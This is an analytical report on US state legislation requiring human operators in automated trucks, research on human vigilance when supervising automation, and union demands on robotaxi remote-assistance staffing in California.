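A 2017 Colorado law allows anyone to use an automated driving system, including in a truck, if the system can obey every traffic law. A task force of state transport and public-safety officials reviews companies' plans. HB25-1122 would have required commercial vehicles using these systems to carry a person with a commercial driving licence, watching the road and ready to step in. The House passed the bill 55 to 9 and the Senate 27 to 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle* (2025).

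The Sum & Substance's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation* (2025) gives unusual detail about who wanted the bill. Senator Larry Liston, a Republican sponsor, said that the Teamsters had approached him and a Democratic colleague about running it in the Senate. Carl Smith, a lobbyist for the railway workers' union SMART, told senators that trucking was the railways' main competitor and that automated trucks would give it "an unfair advantage". A railway union was openly asking for a rule to handicap trucks, ninety years after the railways' interest in truck weight limits. Smith's testimony shows that some of the bill's support was unrelated to preventing crashes, though not whether the bill would prevent them. The House sponsor, Sheila Lieder, a Democrat, said the issue was about both safety and labour, and pointed out that the truck maker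 PACCAR had chosen to put people back in the cabs of its test trucks.

Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on May 29, 2025. In his veto letter, quoted in Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*, he acknowledged that the bill was meant to address safety concerns but argued that it would "risk undermining a process that is currently working". He also wrote that Colorado would be the first state with such a mandate. He overlooked Kentucky, which at the time required a human driver in its heaviest automated trucks, though only for a trial period.

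The sponsors answered some of these objections in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* (2026), which applied to trucks of 26,001 pounds or more and exempted the driverless crash-barrier trucks that Colorado uses to shield road crews. Its requirement would have expired on September 1, 2031, unless legislators renewed it. By November 1, 2030, the chief of the State Patrol would have had to report on how the requirement had affected safety and recommend whether to keep it.

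Other details were less suited to improving safety. The person had to be in the cab, but in the driver's seat only if the truck carried hazardous materials. It is hard to see how someone in the passenger seat could take the wheel of a truck at 65 mph. The study was also flawed, because with driverless trucks banned throughout Colorado, the State Patrol would have had none to compare with the trucks that carried a person. It would have needed data from Texas or Arizona to tell whether the person made a difference. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether a human in the cab reduces crashes at all.

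The fine started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence. A tenth offence would have cost $512,000, so no company could have treated the fines as a cost of doing business.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) records votes of 59 to 4 in the House on May 9 and 27 to 8 in the Senate on May 12. Governor Polis vetoed the bill on May 28. According to Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* (2026), he reasoned that human error is the leading cause of crashes and that the bill would hold back innovation in traffic safety. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that he also thought it would deprive the state of self-driving systems that could make roads safer. The point about human error is a better argument for automation than against this bill, which would have left the automated system driving and added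 a person to watch it. The stronger argument against the bill is cost. A truck that must carry a licensed driver saves little on wages, so fewer companies would bring one to Colorado.

### The referendum that did not happen

Colorado's 2026 bill began as an attempt to bypass the governor, who cannot veto a measure that the legislature refers to the voters. The Teamsters rallied at the capitol in Denver for what they called the country's first statewide ballot question on automated vehicles. They had reason to expect to win. A 2026 poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which lobbies for stricter vehicle standards, found that 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks.

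The House passed the bill without its referendum clause, so it needed the governor's signature. On May 11 the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 4 to 3 against an amendment that would have put the question on the November 3, 2026, ballot (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, 2026). The committee then advanced the bill by 6 votes to 1. The governor had vetoed its predecessor a year earlier.

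At hearings on the same day, the Teamsters, the state AFL-CIO and Climate Jobs Colorado were in favour of the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1286* (2026). The industry association AVIA, the Colorado Department of Transportation and the State Patrol opposed it. The State Patrol's opposition deserves more weight than AVIA's, because its officers attend truck crashes and gain nothing from sales of automated trucks. However, the State Patrol answers to the governor, who would decide on the bill, so its testimony was not fully independent.

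### Kentucky, Texas and other states

Kentucky's HB 7 of 2024 set up a legal framework for driverless vehicles. Its sponsors included a clause requiring a qualified human driver in any fully autonomous vehicle over 62,000 pounds until July 31, 2026 (Kentucky General Assembly, *An Act relating to autonomous vehicles*, 2024). The weight included the trailer, so the clause covered most fully loaded tractor-trailers.

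In Kentucky the usual positions were reversed, and the Teamsters fought a bill to allow driverless vehicles. Their regional vice-president, Avral Thompson, called it "a threat to middle-class jobs and public safety" in Autobody News' *Kentucky Vetoes Driverless Vehicle Bill Amid Safety Concerns*. Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, vetoed the bill because he wanted a longer period of testing with licensed drivers, for cars as well as trucks. The legislature overrode him by 58 to 40 and 21 to 15, TruckDriversUS reported. These fairly narrow votes were enough because Kentucky needs only a majority of each chamber's members to override a veto, whereas bills passed by much larger majorities in other states did not become law.

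A human-operator requirement became law as a concession in a pro-industry bill, with an end date that suited companies not yet ready to run trucks without drivers. In 2025 a Kentucky legislator proposed moving the date to 2031. Temporary rules gain supporters who want to renew them, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a rule will lapse.

In Texas, HB 4402 would have allowed a commercial vehicle to drive itself only with a human operator physically present. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* attributes the bill to concerns about unmanned trucks in unpredictable driving conditions. The Teamsters (2025) pressed for it just as Aurora began running trucks without drivers. The House transportation committee approved it on May 7, 2025, and sent it to the committee that schedules floor votes, but Plural's *HB 4402* (2025) shows no further progress. Texas instead enacted a state authorisation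 system for driverless commercial vehicles. The unions lost before the bill could reach the governor, in a state where the industry was already operating and labour has few allies in the majority party.

Legislators in Nevada (SB 395), Maryland (HB 1447), Indiana and New York have also proposed similar requirements. In 2026 the Teamsters listed nine states besides Colorado where they were campaigning for rules on automated vehicles: California, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Missouri, New York, Virginia and Washington. New York came closest to the unions' goal, through an older testing law that kept a licensed person behind the wheel. No state appears to have passed a permanent law requiring a human operator in heavy trucks specifically.

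### Why large majorities were not enough

Several of these bills passed with enough votes to override a veto. California requires two-thirds of each chamber for an override, as Transport Topics explained in *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*, and AB 316 won 36 of the Senate's 40 votes. Colorado also requires two-thirds, or 44 representatives and 24 senators, and both of its bills had more than that.

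Colorado legislators could not override Polis's vetoes because he issued them after the annual session had ended. The Senate passed each bill one day before adjournment, and Polis vetoed the 2025 bill about three weeks after adjournment and the 2026 bill about two weeks after. The 2026 bill had sat in the House for seven weeks between its first committee and its second. Had the sponsors moved it in March, Polis would have had to act while the legislature was still in session. California's legislature had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979, FreightWaves noted, and the Democrats who control it were unlikely to override a governor of their own party.

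Legislators also risk little by voting for a bill they expect the governor to veto. They please the Teamsters and don't have to answer for a company that builds its freight terminal in Arizona instead. This would explain why support was so broad and so little came of it. The vote on the Colorado referendum fits this explanation, since the amendment would have made the bill likely to become law, and it failed. But only seven senators took part, and some may have disliked putting a technical question on the ballot or paying for the referendum. The shelving of AB 33 is also consistent with this explanation, though a sponsor can have many reasons to hold a bill back.

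Unlike legislators, governors run the agencies whose authority these bills would have reduced, and in both states the agencies advised against the bills. Governors also take the blame for a weak economy, and the companies could credibly threaten to go elsewhere. Skyler McKinley, who works with AVIA, told The Sum & Substance that firms "don't have to test in this market". In Olson's terms, a governor is one of the few people in state politics with a reason to care about the small gains that driverless freight might spread over millions of residents. A governor also has reason to care about a handful of technology companies with money and prestige, and both motives are reasons to oppose the bills.

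The vetoes were part of a wider pattern in Colorado. According to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026), Polis rejected 12 bills in 2026, a personal record, and sided with the technology industry on at least five, including limits on using AI to set prices and wages. This makes it less likely that he vetoed the truck bill over a specific weakness in it. Newsom's record on trucks is more mixed. His first veto left California's ban in place for another 31 months, and the DMV then replaced it with stricter testing requirements than Texas has. The Teamsters never got their law, but trucks already hauling freight without drivers in Texas could not do so in California, the companies' home state.

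Both governors were in their last terms, and their successors take office in January 2027. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, said the lawsuit could test how the next governor would balance labour against Silicon Valley. Xavier Becerra, the Democrat who faced the Republican Steve Hilton in November's election, promised to reverse the DMV's truck rules if he won. That would take longer than signing a bill, because repeal would require public notice and comment, and the DMV took 20 months to go from first draft to final rules. If repeal cost companies more than $50 million in a year, the DMV would first have to produce the same kind of economic study the Teamsters accuse it of skipping. A governor who wanted quicker results could appoint a DMV director who read "unreasonable risk" strictly and granted few driverless permits.

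## Does a human in the cab make an automated truck safer?

The unions argue that a trained driver will catch what the computer misses. No published study appears to compare crash rates for automated trucks with and without a person aboard. The best evidence comes from experiments on people who supervise automated cars and from a federal investigation of a death in Arizona.

### What a person could do

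Someone in the driver's seat could brake or steer when the system misreads the road. The argument for having a driver is strongest for unusual hazards, such as a mattress in the lane or a road worker waving traffic onto the wrong side. A human driver understands these at once, but they may be new to the software.

A human in the cab is also useful when the truck is stopped. Under federal rules, drivers must recheck many loads soon after setting off, and must set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes of stopping on a highway. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead of triangles. The federal trucking agency refused at the end of 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

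Police and fire crews also expect to find a driver they can talk to. Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that California now requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to keep their vehicles out of areas that emergency officials close electronically. The same page carried a story about Wade Dickinson, a trucker who saw another truck overturn in Illinois at 3 a.m. He pulled the driver from the wreck and stopped the bleeding with an improvised tourniquet, minutes before anyone else arrived. A driverless truck could at most have called for help, and crash statistics would not record the loss of that kind of aid.

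Most of these jobs don't need someone aboard for the whole trip. Terminal staff can check loads, and roadside crews can set out warning triangles, though they can rarely get there within ten minutes on an empty stretch of West Texas. Only hazard-spotting needs a person to pay attention for the whole trip, which people do badly.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals the longer they sat at their screens. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists conditions that cause it, including long spells on the task, too little stimulation and few events that need a response. Supervising a good automated truck involves all of these. If the system made one dangerous mistake every million miles, an observer who rode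 100,000 miles a year would face one about every ten years.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), the psychologists Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton asked volunteers to watch for hazards in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes. According to the Texas radio station KTTZ, volunteers in this line of research had to distinguish cars that had stopped safely at junctions from cars that stuck out into their lane, which the automation could not do. At the end of the drive, volunteers spotted 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly and found the work stressful.

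The group's next experiment found a decline of up to 21%, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). Ordinary driving is tiring too, but *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) found that vigilance declined more steeply under automation than in manual driving.

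Keeping people's eyes on the road does not fully solve the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Seventy-six of them supervised a car that drove itself faultlessly for about 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then swerved away to reveal a stationary object, and the automation did nothing. Twenty-one drivers, or 28%, hit the object even though they were looking at it. Some never put their hands on the wheel. All 21 had reported high trust in the system, and they expected the car to deal with the object.

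Other experiments are more encouraging. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, distracted people with visual tasks of various lengths and then showed them a road scene. People distracted for longer were no slower or less likely to notice an imminent hazard straight ahead. But participants only had to press a button, while the drivers on the test track had to decide that the car was wrong and override it.

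It is uncertain how far these findings apply to truckers. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between classic vigilance tasks and the tasks in driving experiments, and large differences between simulators and real roads. A professional truck driver may do better than a student in a simulator, but the drive from Dallas to Houston takes about four hours, six times as long as the simulated one.

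Researchers also disagree about why an observer's attention lapses. Greenlee's group blames the effort of constant watching, while McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, stress monotony and having too little to do. A company could give the observer small extra duties if monotony is the problem, but those duties would make things worse if the problem is effort.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

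On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash and published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

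The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to rely on the operator to respond. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

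The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds straight, and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and prevent the crash.

That finding is the best evidence for the unions' claim, since an attentive operator would probably have saved a life. But a law requiring a trained person in the vehicle would have changed nothing in Tempe. The operator had completed a three-week course, covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode and won a performance award. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails.

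Uber had made the job harder about five months earlier by cutting its crews from two people to one, which let it run more test vehicles. The remaining operator had to watch the road and log unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, even though earlier checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules.

Uber had also come to rely on the operator in place of other safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving because Volvo's radar and its own could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Uber needed a human to step in when its software was weakest, but those moments were too rare to keep the human alert.

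When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each vehicle and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Unlike a licence requirement, these measures directly address the difficulty of staying alert.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Drivers whose union wins them a place in the cab could also take the blame for an automated system's mistakes.

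### Driverless trucks in Texas since 2025

When Aurora announced its Texas service on May 1, 2025, nobody sat behind the wheel, though an observer rode in the back on some trips. Less than three weeks later, it moved the observer into the driver's seat. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts" in its vehicle. Urmson said the truck was safe without the change, citing 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles. A photograph in Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) showed Aurora's first driverless truck without the badge of Peterbilt, PACCAR's brand.

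The Colorado bill's sponsor cited PACCAR's request as a reason to require drivers, but the request is weak evidence about the software. PACCAR said it was worried about its own hardware, and manufacturers have legal and reputational reasons to be cautious. The request does show that a company with detailed knowledge of the truck saw some value in having a person up front.

The observer's exact role is unclear. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. This makes the safety record harder to interpret, because a mile without a crash is evidence for the software only if the observer didn't prevent a crash.

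Companies kept observers in their automated trucks for a long time. In spring 2026 Overdrive was still asking whether federal working-hour limits would apply to the observer on Aurora's new 1,000-mile route. Kodiak still had an observer aboard between Dallas and Houston in September, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak said its trucks were completing the run without the observer taking control, which is useful evidence of how they perform on ordinary days but weaker evidence of how they handle rare events.

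No fatal crash of a heavy truck driving itself with an empty cab appears to have been made public by early December 2026, and Aurora has been credited with 250,000 miles without an incident. Trucks with safety drivers have crashed, however. In April 2022 an automated TuSimple truck swerved into a concrete barrier on an interstate in Tucson. TuSimple blamed a person in the cab, who was there as a safeguard, for restarting the system incorrectly, after which the truck followed an outdated steering command.

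### How many miles would settle it

A record with no fatal crashes is weak evidence of safety when such crashes are rare. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would produce no fatal crashes less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate they can't rule out is about 3/n.

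Human-driven large trucks have roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, though the figure varies by year and counting method. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 200 million miles. The table applies the formula to shorter distances.

| Miles with no fatal crash | Highest rate not ruled out, per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 500,000 (one phase of California's tests) | 600 | 400 |
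| 40 million | 7.5 | 5 |
| 200 million | 1.5 | 1 |

Aurora's driverless mileage alone can't rule out that its trucks are 800 times as deadly as human-driven ones, but simulation and millions of test miles with safety drivers make that very unlikely.

Aurora could drive roughly 40 million miles a year with its planned fleet of 200 trucks. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) reported that the company expected annual revenue of about $80 million at more than $2 a mile. At that pace, 200 million miles would take at least five years. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that the engineering company Roush aimed to be building Aurora trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. A thousand trucks could drive 200 million miles in about a year, but if they were only as safe as human drivers, they would be expected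 to have about three fatal crashes over that distance.

The test is also hard for a safe truck to pass. A truck twice as safe as a human driver would have only a 22% chance of covering 200 million miles without a fatal crash. After one fatal crash, it would need about 316 million miles in total to meet the same standard. Highways are safer per mile than other roads, so a fair benchmark for trucks that stay on interstates would be a lower fatal crash rate, which would take more miles to demonstrate. Each major change to the software or hardware also makes earlier miles weaker evidence of the current truck's safety.

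Injury crashes would give an earlier answer because they are more common. The national rate is one for every 2.9 million miles, so about 8.7 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show parity with human drivers. Aurora's planned fleet could drive that in under three months. The count would have to include crashes that other motorists caused, as the national figures do.

The unions' question is whether an automated truck is safer with a person aboard, and showing that automated trucks are as safe as human drivers would not answer it. If trucks with an empty cab had one fatal crash per 100 million miles and an observer halved that rate, researchers would need about 4.7 billion miles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a year's driving for more than 23,000 trucks in each group, and legislators will have to decide long before trucks have driven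 that far.

A company could learn what observers contribute more quickly by recording every time one took over, then simulating what the truck would have done otherwise. California collected takeover counts until April 2026, but they were hard to compare between companies. A better-designed version would have been the most direct evidence available on the unions' claim that a human in the cab makes the truck safer.

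### The case for requiring a person now

A human observer is cheap insurance against crashes while fleets are small. A long-haul driver costs a carrier roughly $1 a mile in pay and benefits, so putting one in every Aurora truck for 40 million miles a year would cost about $40 million. Aurora used $225 million in operating cash in the second quarter of 2026, according to CFi.CN. An observer who caught only one dangerous error in four would still prevent crashes, provided the company kept every other safeguard in place.

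The public also has little information to check the companies' assurances against. According to Overdrive, Teamsters leaders in California complained that companies "still won't fully disclose safety data". Other people on the road could be hit by an automated truck, and they have not agreed to take part in a trial.

This argument supports a mandate that would put the person in the driver's seat, keep their shifts short and use a camera to check that they were watching the road. The company would have to report takeovers, and the requirement would end once the fleet had a good enough record on injury crashes. Colorado's 2026 bill had an end date, but it let the person sit anywhere in the cab for most loads.

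### The case against

An observer becomes less valuable as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and the observer is less likely to catch them, but the cost per mile stays the same. At $1 a mile, observers cost $100 million for every 100 million miles. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses, so observers would have to prevent seven or eight deaths over that distance for that benefit alone to cover their cost. Human-driven trucks are involved in fewer than two deaths over the same distance. Counting injuries and property damage would reduce the number of deaths observers would need to prevent, but an observer would still be hard to justify once the trucks were about as safe as human drivers.

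An observer in the cab can also be killed in a crash. Roughly one in six people killed in large-truck crashes is in the truck, and an empty cab removes that risk.

Carriers automate trucks to save the driver's wages. Aurora plans to charge carriers more than 85 cents a mile to use its driving system in their own trucks, CFi.CN reported. Few carriers would pay that on top of a driver's wages. A long-lasting requirement for a human in the cab would therefore keep fleets small and slow the collection of data that could justify lifting it.

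In its testimony against Colorado's bill, *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026), the libertarian Reason Foundation argued that automated systems can't drive drunk, drowsy or distracted, and cited Waymo's much lower rate of insurance claims. Waymo's record comes from passenger cars, mostly on city streets, so it shows that automated driving can be very safe, but not that automated highway trucks already are. The testimony's stronger point was that Colorado's State Patrol can already impound an unsafe driverless vehicle, so the state could act against a company with a bad record without banning all the others.

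California's staged permits are a compromise, because they require a safety driver only while the system is least proven and a human observer is most useful. Since the test mileage can't prove that a system is safe, much depends on how quickly officials order a person back into the cab after early crashes.

Remote staff can do part of an observer's job, such as talking to police or advising a truck that has stopped at a confusing road closure, but they can't set out warning triangles or pull someone from a wreck. Remote control also introduces errors of its own. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described a federal crash report in which Tesla classified an incident involving a Model Y as a remote-operator collision. A company that replaces the person in the cab with a remote driver would face many of the same attention problems, and the remote driver would have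 a narrower view of the road and a delayed connection.

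## What do unions ask of robotaxi companies?

California already lets robotaxis carry paying passengers without a driver, so unions there have focused on the workers who support the cars from outside instead of asking for a driver in each one. Their demands cover how many of these workers a company employs, where they work, and how fast one can reach a car that has stopped in the road. The service workers' union SEIU put these demands into a state bill, SB 1246, which became law in September 2026 after legislators removed its main staffing rules. In Boston, New York and Washington, DC, unions and their allies have tried to keep driverless cars out.

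### Blocked fire engines and the Cruise crash

The complaints began with firefighters. In the August 2023 presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, City and County of San Francisco officials said the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. Cars had stopped in the path of fire engines, come close to hitting crews or driven into emergency scenes. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, so the city knew only about the cases its crews had written down.

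On October 2, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in a crash. Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played a video of it. The DMV later said that it had seen only the first part, up to the initial stop, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. It learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video ten days after the meeting. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show the whole video, that a poor internet connection had sometimes interfered, and that staff had not described what the officials might be missing.

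Cruise had also left the dragging out of a crash report to the federal safety agency, NHTSA. The omission was exposed only when two agencies compared information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The duty to report did not stop Cruise from withholding the information, but it made the omission an offence.

### Two bills of 2024

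California lawmakers responded to such incidents with two bills, and Governor Newsom signed one and vetoed the other. Police could not ticket a driverless car because the law addressed tickets to drivers. Under AB 1777, the bill he signed, officers can now send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance", which the company must pass on to the DMV, according to Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. The notice carries no fine. It is meant to help the DMV adjust permits when problems recur, according to the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting's *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* (2024).

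AB 1777 also gave emergency crews a way to reach the company. A worker must answer the emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and each robotaxi must have a two-way voice link. When an official sends a message closing off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. These duties began on July 1, 2026.

The other bill, AB 3061, would have required companies to report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement (a handover from the automated system to a person), as well as any assault on a passenger or safety driver. Newsom supported its intent but said its timetable was infeasible for the DMV. The DMV's April 2026 rules include much of what the bill sought. For about a year and a half in between, including during a power outage in San Francisco, the public depended largely on what companies chose to reveal.

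### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests came in such a "concentrated spike" that its staff fell behind. Cars waited in the road for an answer. Stanford CIS noted that some of them blocked other robotaxis, so workers might have had to free the cars in a particular order.

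In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had not yet published a count of its stalled robotaxis. It came out at a city hearing in March that the fleet had stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, so the figure does not mean that 1,500 cars stalled, as some accounts reported.

Most of the cars eventually moved without anyone going to fetch them. Waymo had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, according to SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, testified that dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that one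 call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

The failure happened because the software sent too many requests and there were too few people to answer them. A company could fix either problem. Waymo said it was updating its software so that cars would recognise a power cut and cross dark signals more decisively. That should help in the next power cut but not necessarily in an earthquake, which could also bring down phone networks and block roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

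### What SEIU asked for

SEIU 1021's *Gig rideshare drivers and community allies rally for stronger California regulations* describes a rally outside a San Francisco robotaxi depot on March 25, 2026, where SEIU members and the California Gig Workers Union, which organises ride-hailing drivers, announced SB 1246. The drivers had a clear interest in slowing the spread of robotaxis. One of them, Hector Castellanos, had told Axios that California should limit self-driving cars to 5% of ride-hailing vehicles.

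The bill contained no such cap. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) sets out the March version, and GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the law as Newsom signed it.

| SEIU's bill, March 2026 | The law, operative July 1, 2028 |
|---|---|
| At least one remote worker for every three robotaxis | No ratio; enough staff to respond immediately to all calls, except when phone networks fail |
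| All remote staff and technicians in the United States, with California licences | Remote drivers only, with a licence valid in California |
| Technician on the scene within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch; the DMV to write guidelines on arrival times |
| Emergency steering wheel and brakes for police, firefighters and tow crews | If a car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it or switch it off |
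| Monthly public figures on how often people took control | Quarterly public figures on stoppages, crashes and response times, by company |
| Fines of $1,000 to $10,000 for blocking traffic or emergency crews | Up to $10,000 for obstructing an emergency for over 30 minutes; up to $5,000 for failing to send a technician |

Other supporters had less to gain than SEIU. The California Professional Firefighters, a union whose members' jobs robotaxis do not threaten, wrote that the fire department had recorded more than 70 cases of interference in 2023. The National Safety Council and the Center for Auto Safety also backed the March version. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) reports that the cities' association Cal Cities was supporting the bill in August. No association of trial lawyers was on the committee's list, and the bill did not address injury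 claims, which suggests that unions and trial lawyers lobby together only when their interests overlap.

The strongest outside support for SEIU's account of the problem came from the federal Department of Transportation, which wants more driverless cars on the road. In July 2026 the department urged developers to fix the interference and warned that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

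### Ten minutes to reach a stranded car

The companies called the 10-minute rule infeasible. They pointed out that California has stretches of highway with more than 60 miles between exits, where a technician might need over an hour to reach a vehicle, and that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. The highway argument is sound, because a technician driving at 65 mph covers about 11 miles in 10 minutes, so a company would need staff waiting all along every desert route.

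But the objection applies mainly to trucks, which the March bill also covered. Robotaxis mostly work in dense cities, where many ambulance services aim to arrive in roughly 10 minutes, though they use sirens. A longer limit for cities and no limit for remote highways would have met much of it.

The bill moved in that direction in May, when its author, Senator Dave Cortese, left the DMV to set the time limits. The final law makes them guidelines that depend on location, traffic and the size of the fleet. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation had warned in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) that a fixed maximum "effectively sets an AV company up for failure". Agency guidelines suit the problem better than a single statewide limit, but the DMV can also make them lenient more easily.

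### How many people should watch the cars?

Of the unions' demands, the staffing ratio would have created the most jobs. The Assembly committee reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not all the cars are on the road at once, so each assistant covers somewhat fewer than 43 active cars. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time workers. For every 1,000 cars in constant service, Waymo would therefore need about 100 employees at its present ratio and 1,400 at SEIU's.

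On an ordinary day, most of those 1,400 would have little to do. In the third quarter of 2026, California's robotaxis stopped for remote help about 73 times an hour. If each request took two minutes, two or three people could handle the statewide average, and a few more could cover the peaks.

If 1,000 cars requested help at once during a blackout, however, and each request again took two minutes, the staffing ratio would matter much more. At Waymo's present ratio, 23 people would need almost an hour and a half to clear the queue. At SEIU's ratio, it would take six minutes. SEIU's ratio would therefore address what went wrong in December 2025, but it is an expensive way to do so, since a company could get a similar result from trained staff on call or from software that requests help less often.

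The research gave little support to a ratio of one person for every three vehicles. The Assembly committee cited a study in which Bogg and Birrell found that a person supervised automated vehicles best when watching about five and could handle nine for short periods. People watching only three tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault. SEIU's side had already changed the ratio to one person for every five vehicles. But the study concerned people who monitor vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants respond to questions sent by the cars, so it doesn't establish how many assistants a company needs.

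Legislators removed the ratio in June. The final law requires each company to have enough staff and network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in its own planning. This focuses on prompt answers, which are what matter, but it lets each company estimate how large an emergency to prepare for. The law also excuses slow responses when phone networks fail for reasons beyond the company's direct control, as they might in an earthquake.

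### Where the remote workers live

SEIU argued for American remote staff partly on safety grounds. A signal takes at least a tenth of a second to travel from San Francisco to Manila and back, and in that time a car at 30 mph moves about five feet. That delay matters if someone is steering the car remotely, but hardly matters if they are telling a stopped car which lane is open. Waymo employs remote staff in the Philippines as well as in other American states, and has told Congress that they do not steer or drive the cars.

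SEIU also made an argument unrelated to safety. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the union said that because automated cars are replacing drivers in the United States, the new jobs should be there too. This is a fair claim about who should benefit from the technology, but the demand for California licences went further. A California licence requires residence in the state, so the rule would have excluded an equally qualified assistant in Arizona.

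The enacted rule covers only remote drivers, who brake and steer in real time, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can keep their jobs as long as they only give advice. The law's nonbinding opening findings still state that people "providing remote input" must be in the United States.

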